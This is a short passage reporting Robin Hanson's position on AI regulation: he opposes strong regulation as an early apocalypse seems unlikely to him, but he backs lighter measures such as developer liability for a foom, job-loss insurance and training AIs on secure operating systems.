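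Hanson did not claim that partiality explained everything. In the Overcoming Bias post where he accused people of "othering" AIs, he added that he would oppose strong regulation for the time being even if he felt much more partial to humans, because an early apocalypse required too many unlikely things to happen together. He was willing to support less burdensome measures, such as making developers liable for a foom, insuring people against the loss of most jobs to robots, and training AIs only on secure operating systems.
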